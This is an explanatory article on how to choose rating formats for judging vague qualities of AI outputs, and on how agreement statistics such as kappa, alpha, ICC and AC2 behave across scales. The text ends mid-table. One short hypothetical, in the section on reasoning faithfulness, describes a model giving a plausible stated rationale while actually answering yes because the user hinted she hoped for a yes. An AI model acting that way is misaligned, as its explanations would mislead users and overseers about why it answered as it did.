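# Choosing a rating scale for human judgements of vague qualities in AI model outputs

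## What is being chosen when a rating scale is chosen?

Developers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need to know whether the models' outputs are good. Sometimes they can test this, for example by checking whether a piece of code runs, but much of what people want from a chatbot has no such test. Competent people can judge whether an answer is helpful or its reasoning holds up, but they have no agreed way to settle borderline cases. To measure vague qualities like these, developers use raters, who read outputs and give a verdict on each. A rater may be a person or another language model, known as an "LLM judge".

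Choosing a rating scale means deciding what form the verdict will take. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who use LLM judges to pick training data usually make this decision once, for convenience, and that hardly any of them test the alternatives. The decision deserves more care, because any information the format has no room for is lost before anyone looks at the results.

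### One answer, five judgements

Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks whether she can move out early. The model replies: "Yes. Clause 9 lets you leave after six months if you give two months' written notice. An email to your landlord will do." A rater could judge how helpful this reply is in any of five ways.

| Question for the rater | Rater's response | What it records | What it discards |
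|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer helpful? | Yes | The answer clears this rater's bar | Where the bar stands, and how far the answer clears it |
| How helpful is it, from 1 to 5? | 4 | A place in an order: above a 3, below a 5 | What cost it the fifth point |
| How helpful is it, from 0 to 100? | 80 | A finer place in the order | The reason for the missing 20, and whether the rater could tell an 80 from a 78 |
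| Is it more helpful than a longer answer that also covers the deposit? | No, the longer one is better | The order of two answers | Whether either one is good enough |
| What is right or wrong with it? | "Right clause, but the lease asks for notice in writing and never mentions email. She'll also want to know about her deposit." | Reasons, and what to fix | Any common unit: ten comments have no average |

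A yes-or-no or pass-or-fail answer is a binary judgement. The 1-to-5 and 0-to-100 questions use graded scales, which have three or more ordered options. Picking the better of two answers, or the best and worst of four, is a comparative judgement. The comment is written feedback. Designers can also build a checklist, which breaks a broad quality into narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer cites the right clause or mentions the deposit, and combines the responses into a score.

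Gondara and colleagues measured some of these losses. They had three LLM judges score the same 15,406 answers, about four for each of 4,000 prompts, in five formats. They measured detail as the number of levels a judge is in effect using, which is one divided by the chance that two answers drawn at random get the same score. A judge who splits answers evenly between yes and no produces a tie half the time, and so uses two levels. On the 0-to-100 scale, the chance of a tie was 10 to 14%, which is equivalent to seven to ten levels. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available numbers, mostly multiples of five. The 1-to-5 scale gave three to four levels, so the 0-to-100 scale carried two to three times as much detail, although it has about twenty times as many numbers.

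Coarse formats also produce more ties for the best score. With yes-or-no verdicts, at least two answers tied for best in 77–78% of prompts, compared with 40–47% on the 0-to-100 scale. The judges were language models set to give their single most probable verdict, so these percentages may not hold for people. But people can't fully rank four answers with only two possible verdicts either.

Comparisons were also flawed, because the judges responded to an answer's position as well as its quality. Two of the three judges tended to favour whichever answer came second, and the third, a model called Nemotron, tended to favour whichever came first. When Gondara and colleagues asked Nemotron to compare two identical answers, it declared a tie only 42% of the time.

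### Why these qualities are vague

Helpfulness has several components. The reply to the tenant is short and direct but leaves out the deposit, and the meaning of "helpful" doesn't settle how much brevity makes up for a missing fact. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) describes such components as dimensions. Words such as "good" and "intelligent" leave open which dimensions count and how to weigh them. Raters who agree on the weights can still disagree about the threshold, or how much help is enough. The standard also depends on the reader's purpose. The reply is enough for a tenant who is only wondering whether to look at other flats, but a tenant about to send the notice also needs to know about the deposit.

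Reasoning quality is vague in the same ways. A rater has to weigh whether each step follows against whether any step is missing, then decide how many gaps an argument can have and still count as sound. That limit varies by rater, because a mathematician will accept an argument that skips steps a student needs.

Faithfulness seems less vague than helpfulness, and designers often treat it that way. *mR3* (2025), a paper on models that score other models' outputs, uses a whole-number score for helpfulness but true or false for the faithfulness of a summary. Here faithfulness means that the source supports every claim in the text. But support can be unclear too. If a lease asks for notice "in writing", it may not be clear whether that supports the claim that an email will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that are borderline only relative to one means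 of settling them from cases that are borderline absolutely, which no inquiry would settle. For example, a glance cannot establish whether a boy is obese in some relative cases, but a calculation might. The email may well be a relative case, since a tenancy statute could settle it, although a rater who has only the lease can't. Helpfulness has absolute borderline cases, because nothing will settle the least amount of help that counts as helpful.

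AI researchers also speak of reasoning faithfulness, a different property, which is whether the reasoning a model states reflects the process that produced its answer. The model might add, "I checked clause 9 and concluded that you can leave." If it actually answered yes because the tenant's wording hinted that she hoped for a yes, the explanation is unfaithful, even if every claim about clause 9 is correct. A rater can check source faithfulness by reading the lease, but a rater who has only the text can at best infer reasoning faithfulness.

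Better instructions solve only part of the problem. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, whose instructions lack context, from vague ones, whose central concept has no good definition ("stereotype" is its example). "Helpful" is ambiguous when the instructions don't say to whom, and a designer can fix that by writing "helpful to a tenant about to give notice". Borderline cases will remain, just as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they do for "tall for an eighteenth-century French man". A designer can go further and stipulate that "helpful" means naming the clause, the notice period and the deposit rule. Raters will then probably agree more, but about something narrower than helpfulness. For this reason, *Position* (2025), which treats the evaluation of AI as a problem of social-science measurement, separates the debate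 over whether a definition captures what people care about from the debate over whether the questions and scores measure what the definition describes. Choosing a rating format belongs to the second debate and cannot fix a bad definition.

In 1907 the French mathematician Émile Borel took roughly the view that a yes-or-no question about a vague quality is a mistake. Égré quotes him as saying that the question of whether some grains make a heap is "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". Borel's remedy was to use probability. Suppose, as in Égré's illustration, that people's thresholds for "tall" follow a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a randomly chosen person calls a man of height *x* tall is then the share of thresholds below *x*, which is about 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm.

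One person's yes or no doesn't show the degree of a quality, but the percentage of yeses among a hundred people does to some extent. This works only because the raters' thresholds differ. If all hundred set their threshold for "tall" at exactly 180 cm, the percentage would jump from 0 to 100 at that height and wouldn't reflect any other difference in height.

The percentage also doesn't show whether raters thought only one answer was reasonable. If 60 raters answer yes and 40 answer no, they may firmly disagree, or all 100 may have found both answers reasonable and picked one because they had to. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves that forced choices cannot in general distinguish such cases, even when raters make no mistakes. It proposes letting raters tick every option they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe"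 that means "both". The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that if developers choose an LLM judge by its agreement with forced-choice ratings, it can perform up to 31% worse than the judge they would have chosen using the tick-all-that-apply answers.

Raters may not see some qualities as matters of degree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had people compare a model's next turn in a conversation with the turn a professional writer had written. After pilot studies, they settled on five points for similarity of content, three for similarity of style (people found five confusing) and yes or no for whether the model's turn was reasonable. They had also tried comparisons for reasonableness, but people struggled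 to rank one reasonable reply above another. These pilots covered only one kind of dialogue, but their results are a good reason to run a pilot when choosing a scale.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

Many papers use "Likert scale" for any single 1-to-5 rating, such as the "Likert-5" format that Gondara and colleagues tested. But in the method that the American social psychologist Rensis Likert published in 1932, people said how far they agreed with each of a series of statements, and the scale was the sum of their responses. One careless response has little effect on a sum over eight statements, while with a single question it is the whole score. In this respect, a checklist is closer to Likert's method than a single 1-to-5 rating is.

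Another mistake is to assume that the steps on a graded scale are equal. A graded scale gives ordinal data, which means that a 5 ranks above a 4 and a 4 above a 3, but nobody has established that the two steps are the same size. A thermometer, by contrast, gives interval data, in which the step from 10 to 11 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 21. Subasic and colleagues, not their raters, set the gaps when they coded their three levels of style as 1, 3 and 5, and their yes-or-no question as 1 and 5.

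An average rating depends on the size of the gaps between points on the scale. Suppose one system's two answers both get a 4, and a rival's get a 2 and a 5. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so the first system wins. Now suppose that raters save the 5 for exceptional answers, and that a 7 would represent such an answer more fairly. The rival then averages 4.5 and wins, even though the answers are still ranked in the same order. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone how large the gaps are, and researchers still argue over whether averaging ordinal ratings is acceptable in practice.

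### Reliability and validity

Ratings can go wrong in largely unrelated ways, and a format that helps with one may not help with the others.

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same outputs the same ratings, or put them in the same order. It can be low even when the ratings have no other problem. Suppose one rater judges the lease answers for tenants in a hurry, and another judges them for tenants about to sign something. Each would give the same ratings again next month, and each set of ratings fairly measures helpfulness to one kind of reader, but the two raters disagree throughout the list.

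Intra-rater reliability is how consistently a rater gives the same output the same rating on seeing it again. Two raters might become strict on Monday while rating a batch of superb answers, then lenient on Friday while rating a batch of poor ones. On each day they agree with each other and put the answers in the right order, but if they saw Monday's lease answer again on Friday, both would change its rating from 3 to 4.

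Validity is how far a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose every rater gives the lease answer a 5 because it cites a clause by number, and would do so again tomorrow, but none of them checks the lease. If that clause is actually about pets, the ratings are perfectly reliable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on LLM judges, uses Jacobs and Wallach's finer breakdown of validity, which includes two types that apply here. Content validity requires a measure to capture every relevant aspect of the quality, and these raters leave out whether the citation is correct. Predictive validity requires the ratings to forecast something observable, such as whether tenants who follow highly rated advice get out of their leases.

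High agreement is therefore weak evidence for a format on its own. A designer can nearly always raise agreement by asking about something shallower.

### What the ratings are for

The best format also depends on what the ratings are for. Developers use them to rank systems, to decide whether a particular output is acceptable, and to train models.

Ranking needs only an order, which comparisons supply directly. A common way to turn many comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes. It gives each item a strength, and the chance that an item of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* is

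1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Two outputs of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one unit raises the stronger output's chance to 73%. The same paper cites a 2017 finding by Carlson and Montgomery that scores built from people's pairwise choices measured social-science concepts more reliably than experts' direct ratings did. But the formula uses only the differences between strengths. Adding ten to every strength changes no prediction, so the scores have no fixed zero or pass mark, and a bad output can score high if the others are worse.

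A developer deciding whether to show the lease answer to a tenant needs a pass mark. A binary judgement builds it into the question, while a graded scale leaves someone to choose a cut-off afterwards. *WebDevJudge* (2025), a test of LLM judges on web development, found that where one page was clearly preferable, the judges did better by comparing two pages than by grading each alone. When they had to grade a page alone, they did better with yes-or-no criteria than with a multi-point scale. However, a single rating is an unreliable basis for deciding whether to show an output. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, the decision to allow or suppress an output based on one rating differed from the decision of the whole population of raters for 30% of outputs.

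For training, a developer can turn ratings into a reward, a number that training pushes the model to increase, or keep the best-rated answers and train on those. Written comments offer another route, since somebody can use them to rewrite the answers. A developer who keeps only the best answer to each prompt has to break ties at random, and under a yes-or-no format most picks become random draws. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 models to test how this affects the results. Models trained on picks from the rating formats generally beat models trained on randomly chosen answers, but no format beat another under more than one of the four LLM judges that did the final evaluation. The models trained on yes-or-no picks did trail those trained on 1-to-5 picks in all 12 comparisons, but most of the margins were too small for the experiment to confirm.

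## How is agreement measured, and can figures from different scales be compared?

Raters may well agree a higher percentage of the time when they only have to say yes or no, because they have fewer ways to differ. This is a common argument for binary judgements. But raters are also more likely to match by chance when there are only two answers, so the advantage can shrink or reverse under a statistic that corrects for chance. Researchers use several such statistics, and a figure of 0.7 means something different in each.

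### Exact agreement and luck

Exact agreement is the share of outputs that two raters score identically. If two people rate 100 answers and give the same score to 60 of them, exact agreement is 60%. With three or more raters, there are two ways to calculate it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the share of items on which all the raters match, while other researchers calculate it for each pair of raters and average the results. If three people answer yes or no by flipping coins, all three will match on about 25% of items, but the average for pairs will be about 50%. A percentage from a study with three or more raters is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies the method.

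Cohen's kappa corrects for luck when there are two raters:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the exact agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave each answer at their usual rate without looking at the outputs. p_e is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates for each possible answer and adding the products. Kappa is 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting matching pairs of raters and pooling everyone's rates.

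Suppose two raters match on 60% of outputs and use every available answer equally often. On a yes-or-no question, they would match by chance 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. On a five-point scale, they would match by chance only 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 20% of the time, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The same 60% agreement is therefore a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement on the yes-or-no question, but halfway on the five-point scale.

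Suppose the raters match on 80% of outputs on a yes-or-no scale and 70% on a five-point scale, again using every answer equally often. Percentage agreement is higher on the yes-or-no scale, but agreement corrected for chance is slightly higher on the five-point scale, with a kappa of 0.63 compared with 0.60.

### Near misses

Exact agreement and plain kappa treat a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. That makes sense for unordered categories but wastes information on a graded scale. Quadratic-weighted kappa uses the squared gap between the two scores instead:

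κ_q = 1 − (average squared gap between the raters) / (average squared gap expected by luck)

If two raters use every point on a five-point scale equally often, the average squared gap between their scores expected by chance is 4. Suppose they agree on 60 of 100 answers and differ by one point on the other 40. Their average squared gap is 0.4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90. If one rater gave a 1 and the other a 5 on each of those 40 answers, the average squared gap would be 6.4 and weighted kappa would be −0.60. Plain kappa is 0.50 in both cases because it ignores the size of a disagreement.

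Weighted kappa also depends heavily on the number of points on the scale. In every row of this table, the raters agree on 60% of outputs, differ by one point on the rest, and use all the points equally often.

| Points on the scale | Exact agreement | Plain kappa | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 60% | 0.56 | 0.98 |

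Part of this rise is justified, because a one-step difference on an eleven-point scale is a smaller disagreement than yes against no. But if a paper reports plain kappa for its binary question and weighted kappa for its five-point question, the five-point question will look far better than it would with plain kappa. Squaring the gaps between ratings also assumes equal steps, which graded scales don't guarantee.

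Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, and it still works when some raters have skipped some outputs:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output. D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of rater or output. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1, which gives a result close to plain kappa. For an interval scale, disagreement is the squared difference between the two ratings. For an ordinal scale, where steps are not assumed to be equal, the researcher counts the ratings in the pool that lie between the two points, adds half of those at each point, and squares the total. A one-step difference therefore counts for more in a part of the scale that raters use often than in a part they rarely use.

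Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, used the ordinal version of alpha. They had language models translate English sentences into another language and back, and three professional linguists rated from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Across 300 sentences, the linguists' exact agreement was 51%, but 79% of their ratings were within one point and alpha was 0.69. Burkert and colleagues gave more weight to alpha and to agreement within one point, because exact agreement on a five-point scale is inherently low.

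### One rater or a panel

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the outputs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a version that treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the output, an effect of the rater (some are lenient) and a leftover error. If V stands for the variance of each part, the ICC of a single rater is

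ICC(A,1) = V_output / (V_output + V_rater + V_error)

and the ICC of the average of *k* raters is

ICC(A,k) = V_output / (V_output + (V_rater + V_error) / k).

The "A" stands for absolute agreement, so differences in leniency between raters lower the ICC. They don't affect an ordinary correlation. If one rater scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, but the single-rater ICC is 0.77.

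Researchers can't observe these variances directly, so they estimate them from a table in which *k* raters have each scored the same *n* outputs. An analysis of variance splits the variation in that table into mean squares for outputs (MS_O), raters (MS_R) and error (MS_E). The single-rater estimate is then

(MS_O − MS_E) / (MS_O + (k − 1) × MS_E + (k/n) × (MS_R − MS_E)).

Averaging cancels out much of the raters' noise, so the ICC of a panel can be far higher than that of any member. If *r* is the ICC of one rater, the panel's ICC is

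k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If one rater's ICC is 0.40, the average of three such raters has an ICC of 0.67, and the average of twelve has an ICC of 0.89. Li and colleagues report 0.899 for a panel of twelve graduate students on one set of open-ended questions. If that is the reliability of the twelve-person average, as their description suggests, the ICC of one student would be about 0.43.

A developer who plans to collect one rating per output should therefore look for the single-rater figure, even if the panel's figure is high. Papers don't always make clear which one they report. Two formats can't be meaningfully compared if one figure is for a single rater's scores and the other is for a panel's average.

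The ICC also depends on which outputs the raters see. In the example above, an ICC of 0.40 could come from an output variance of 1 and a combined rater and error variance of 1.5. If the developer then removes all the weak answers and the output variance falls to 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.14. The raters are exactly as careful as before, but the outputs differ less from one another.

### When nearly every rating is high

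Kappa depends on the mix of outputs in the same way, even for a yes-or-no question. Suppose two raters judge 100 lease answers. Both say yes to 45 and both say no to 45. On five answers only the first rater says yes, and on another five only the second does. They agree on 90% of the answers, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.80.

The next 100 answers are better. Both raters say yes to 85 and no to 5, and each again says yes to 5 that the other rejects. They still agree on 90%, but each now says yes 90% of the time, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

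Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The lower kappa reflects weaker agreement about which answers to reject. In the first batch, the second rater also rejected 45 of the 50 answers that the first rater rejected, but in the second batch, only five of ten. A developer who wants raters to catch bad answers should worry about that, even though the percentage of matches is the same. Some statisticians still treat the paradox as a defect in the statistic.

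Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *From Judgments to Issues*. They had a language model split Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and set out the facts, the judge's reasoning, the outcome and a summary for each. Two tax-law experts rated 28 of these issues from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, and nearly all their ratings were 4s and 5s. The researchers expected kappa to be unreliable here, so they relied on Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently. It was 0.93 or higher for all nine qualities. Four of the qualities show how far the statistics can diverge.

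| Quality rated | Exact agreement | Quadratic-weighted kappa | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the issue | 64% | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Legal language | 89% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Form of the summary | 79% | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Statement of the outcome | 100% | Undefined | 1.00 |

Both experts rated the outcome 5 for every issue, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The choice of statistic also changes which qualities look reliable. For example, generality has the lowest AC2 of the nine qualities but the second-highest weighted kappa.

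For a yes-or-no question, the agreement that Gwet's method expects from luck is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yeses. This is 50% when the raters split evenly, but it falls to 18% when they say yes 90% of the time, whereas Cohen's estimate rises to 82%. On the two batches of lease answers, Gwet's coefficient therefore goes up from 0.80 to 0.88 while kappa goes down from 0.80 to 0.44. On a graded scale, AC2 also gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a one-point miss earns 94% of the credit for an exact match. The expected agreement is then

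p_e = W / (k(k − 1)) × Σ π_c(1 − π_c),

where *k* is the number of points, π_c is the average share of ratings at point *c*, and W is the sum of the credits over every possible pair of scores.

The result for the form of the summary shows that AC2 can be high even when two experts never pick out the same summary as weaker. Their average scores were 4.86 and 4.93, and they never differed by more than a point, which is enough to work out all the ratings. Both experts gave a 5 to 22 of the 28 summaries. Only the first expert gave a 4 to four of the others, and only the second gave a 4 to the remaining two. If they had assigned their 4s at random, at the same rates, their expected AC2 would have been 0.985, as high as the actual value.

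Piccioli and colleagues think AC2 represents the experts' agreement more faithfully. It is good evidence that both experts thought almost all the summaries were well written, but not that they could tell a better-written summary from a worse one. Kappa can't settle that either, because the experts gave only six 4s between them. To test it, they would have had to rate some bad summaries.

Burkert and colleagues avoided this problem by using LLM judges' scores to draw equal numbers of translations from four bands of quality. Most of the translations would otherwise have scored near the top. Their linguists matched exactly on only 51% of ratings, a lower rate than the tax experts reached on any quality, but their alpha of 0.69 is higher than the experts' weighted kappa on all but one quality. The linguists had a wider range of quality to judge, which tends to raise alpha, so the higher figure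 doesn't show that they were better raters. Their alpha would probably be lower on an ordinary batch of mostly good translations.

### Merging five labels into two

Researchers sometimes collect ratings with several labels, find that raters disagree, and merge the labels into two. Davide and Collovà (2026) did this in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a study of why an Italian language model repeats falsehoods from a question. They altered the model's internal workings and had two people label 25 of the resulting answers as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, degraded or already correct. With five labels, the annotators agreed on 68% of answers and kappa was 0.54. (One passage gives 0.45, but the abstract and results table give 0.54, which fits the published label counts.) Merging every label except "corrected" into "not corrected" raised agreement to 84% and kappa to 0.68.

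Merging the five labels into two improved agreement, even after correcting for chance. The annotators had disagreed on eight of the 25 answers, and four of those disagreements were only about how an answer had failed. Davide and Collovà sensibly based their main results on the two-label version. But the case is weak evidence about yes-or-no ratings in general, because the five labels are kinds of result rather than points on a quality scale, and with only 25 answers each kappa has a margin of error of nearly ±0.3.

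In an earlier round, one of the two annotators was a language model. With all five labels, that round had a lower kappa than the all-human round (0.42 against 0.54), but with the labels merged into two, it had a higher one (0.76 against 0.68). The model had used only three of the five labels, and merging them hid this. Someone deciding whether a model could replace a human annotator would have reached opposite conclusions from the same answers, depending on which kappa they used.

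On a true graded scale, whether merging points improves agreement can depend on the statistic. The five-point raters match on 60 answers out of 100 and miss by one point on the other 40, with the misses spread evenly over the scale. If the developer counts 4 and 5 as a pass, only the ten misses between 3 and 4 still count as disagreements. Exact agreement on the same ratings rises from 60% to 90%, and kappa becomes 0.79, which is well above the plain five-point kappa of 0.50 but below the weighted kappa of 0.90.

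### Why verbal bands mislead

Many papers translate these figures into words. The most popular bands come from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement statistics, finds that researchers often apply these bands to both kappa and alpha, while users of the ICC tend to be stricter and often require more than 0.75 to call reliability strong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a kappa of 0.6 as acceptable and 0.8 as strong. Davide and Collovà mention a conventional threshold of 0.70 for a five-level scale. A kappa of 0.68 is therefore "substantial" by Landis and Koch's bands and acceptable by the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, but slightly below the conventional 0.70 threshold.

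Choosing one set of bands wouldn't fix this, because none of them adjusts for the scale or the mix of outputs. In the earlier table, when raters match on 60% of outputs and differ by one step on the rest, their weighted kappa is "slight" on a two-point scale and "almost perfect" on a five-point scale. Raters match on 90% of answers in both batches of lease answers, but their agreement is "substantial" in one batch and "moderate" in the other. *Counting on Consensus* recommends treating agreement as an indicator that depends on context, including how many raters there are, how fine the labels are and how evenly raters use them.

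A band also doesn't reflect what the ratings are for. Ratings with a kappa of 0.5 may be reliable enough to show that one chatbot is better than another over a thousand answers, since errors in individual ratings partly cancel out, but not to decide whether to approve a single answer.

### Which comparisons are fair

To compare two formats fairly, a researcher should have the same raters judge the same outputs in both, in random order and far enough apart that they don't remember their first answers. Otherwise, agreement could differ because one format had an easier or more varied batch of outputs, or more careful raters. The researcher should then report the same statistic for both formats, calculated from the same number of raters.

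Burkert and colleagues compare raters rather than formats, and their comparison meets most of these conditions. Three LLM judges scored the same 300 translations as the three linguists, using the same scale and instructions. Alpha was 0.82 for the judges and 0.69 for the linguists, so the judges were more consistent with each other, though not necessarily more accurate.

Using the same statistic isn't quite enough to compare agreement across two rating formats, because kappa and related statistics change with the number of scale points even when everything else is equal. One solution is to reduce the graded ratings to two levels by applying a pass mark, then compare agreement on them with the same raters' agreement on a direct yes-or-no question. The share of passes should be similar in both sets, or skew will distort the comparison. Applying the pass mark also discards the finer distinctions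 in the graded ratings.

It is often better to compare the formats on a common outcome. Suppose a developer wants to rank ten chatbots. She can split the raters at random into two halves, rank the chatbots using each half's yes-or-no answers, and check how closely the two rankings match. She repeats this for many random splits, then does the same with the 1-to-5 ratings. Both formats produce rankings of the same ten chatbots, so the results can be compared even though the scales have different numbers of points. She should give both formats the same amount of rater time rather than the same number of ratings, because raters can give twice as many ratings in a format that takes half as long.

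Small samples make any of these comparisons unreliable, so the difference between formats needs a margin of error. Piccioli and colleagues calculated a margin of error for their extraction scores by resampling whole court judgments 10,000 times and recalculating the scores each time. The same method works for differences in agreement. Papers can also print a table of how often the two raters gave each pair of scores from 1 to 5, so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they need.

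## Do scales with more points give more reliable ratings than yes or no?

In theory, scales with more points are more reliable than yes or no, and the gain is large when only one person rates each output. Experiments have found smaller gains, but few of them involve several people judging the same text. In a typical study, people give their opinion of a shop or answer questions about themselves, then do so again a few weeks later.

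### From an impression to a rating

Suppose every lease answer has an exact degree of helpfulness, which nobody can observe directly. A rater's impression of an answer equals its true degree of helpfulness plus an error, perhaps because she skims a line or is unusually worried about deposits. The rating scale then uses cutoffs to turn her impression into a rating. A yes-or-no question has one cutoff, above which she says yes, and a five-point scale has four.

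This model goes back to the English statistician Karl Pearson. According to *The Phi-Coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation*, he proposed in 1900 that a two-by-two table of yes and no answers could be treated as two hidden bell curves, each cut into a yes part and a no part.

Let *r* be the correlation between two raters' impressions. If both raters make errors of the same typical size, *r* is also the intraclass correlation (ICC) of a single rater who could report her impression exactly. Now suppose that both raters say yes to whatever they see as the better half of the answers. Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, work out how well their yes-or-no answers correlate. The chance that both impressions fall in the upper half is

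1/4 + arcsin(r) / (2π),

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*. The chance that both fall in the lower half is the same, so the raters match with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the correlation between their answers is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, which is

(2/π) × arcsin(r).

When *r* is 0.6, arcsin(r) is about 0.64. Both raters say yes to 35% of the answers, both say no to another 35%, and they disagree about the remaining 30%. Their yes-or-no ratings correlate at 0.41. Kappa is also 0.41, because each rater says yes exactly half the time.

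Under an older textbook rule, splitting both sets of impressions in half multiplies their correlation by 0.637. Vargha and colleagues point out that this can't be right, since two raters with identical impressions would always give the same answer, so their correlation would stay at 1. The two rules differ by less than 0.02 when *r* is 0.5 or lower.

Adding a few points to the scale recovers most of what the yes-or-no question loses. The table below keeps *r* at 0.6 and assumes both raters use every point equally often. The last column shows how many ratings of each output a developer would need to average to match one uncut impression.

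| Points on the scale | Correlation between two raters | Ratings needed to reach 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Uncut impression | 0.60 | 1 |

The last column comes from the earlier formula for a panel's ICC, called the Spearman-Brown formula. If single yes-or-no ratings correlate at 0.41, the average of two has a reliability of 0.58 and the average of three has a reliability of 0.68. So averaging two yes-or-no ratings is about as reliable as using one very fine-grained rating. The average of two falls slightly further short on correlation with true helpfulness, at 0.74 compared with 0.77 for one uncut impression. The average of three correlates at 0.79.

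The number of yes-or-no ratings needed to match one fine-grained rating depends on how good the raters are. It is 1.8 if *r* is only 0.3, and 3.6 if *r* is 0.9. A finer scale records the small differences that careful raters notice, but much of the extra detail it collects from careless raters is noise.

Two yes-or-no ratings also have to come from two people, and both must read the output. Answering yes or no may be quicker than choosing between 3 and 4, but a long output takes just as long to read. In this example, yes-or-no ratings would save time overall only if each took less than half as long as a rating on the longer scale.

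### When raters set the bar in different places

The calculation so far assumes that both raters set the same bar, but Pearson's model also allows different bars. De Leeuw's *Tetrachoric Correlation* cuts the two bell curves at separate points, *h* and *k*. CorrToolBox, a package for the statistics language R, has a function described in *Computation of the Phi Coefficient* that calculates the correlation between the yes-or-no answers from the hidden correlation and each rater's share of yeses.

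Suppose a lenient rater passes 70% of the lease answers and a strict one passes 30%. Their impressions still correlate at 0.6, but the two raters now agree on only 55% of the answers. The correlation between their verdicts falls from 0.41 to 0.32, and kappa falls to 0.23.

Strictness is a problem on graded scales too. If the strict rater's fine-grained scores were lower by the same amount, about one standard deviation, the single-rater ICC would fall from 0.60 to 0.39. As long as both raters have judged a similar mix of answers, the developer can restore it to 0.60 by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. This doesn't work for yes-or-no ratings, because a "no" from the strict rater could mean that the answer nearly earned a "yes" or that it was terrible.

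Yes-or-no questions give raters less to argue about, as people who favour them often say. A five-point scale has four boundaries, and raters can disagree about where each of them lies. A yes-or-no question has only one, so the designer can put all her effort into explaining it. Raters may still disagree about cases near that boundary, because no instruction will settle all of them when the quality is vague.

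How much that matters depends on how close the outputs are to the bar. In the example with *r* at 0.6 and a shared bar, two raters give the same rating half the time when an answer's true helpfulness is exactly at the bar, 80% of the time when it is one standard deviation away, and 99% of the time when it is two away. If nearly all of a chatbot's answers are either fine or plainly broken, raters will agree well on yes or no, and little information will be lost. A bell curve doesn't fit such answers, so extra points would help less than the table above suggests.

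### An experiment with eleven scales

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people, 134 of them undergraduates, rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated five aspects of the service, such as promptness and cleanliness, on eleven different scales. Ten of the scales had between 2 and 11 points, and on the eleventh, people wrote a number from 0 to 100. Everyone saw the scales in a different random order. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the same questionnaire again.

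The table shows how strongly the ratings on each scale correlated with the same people's ratings at the retest, and how strongly the total for the five aspects correlated with an overall rating of the shop or restaurant. It also shows the scores, from 0 to 100, that people gave each scale for how quick it was to use and how well it let them express their feelings.

| Points | Retest reliability | Correlation with overall rating | "Quick to use" | "Express your feelings" |
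|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 87 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 86 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85 | 64 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 85 | 63 |
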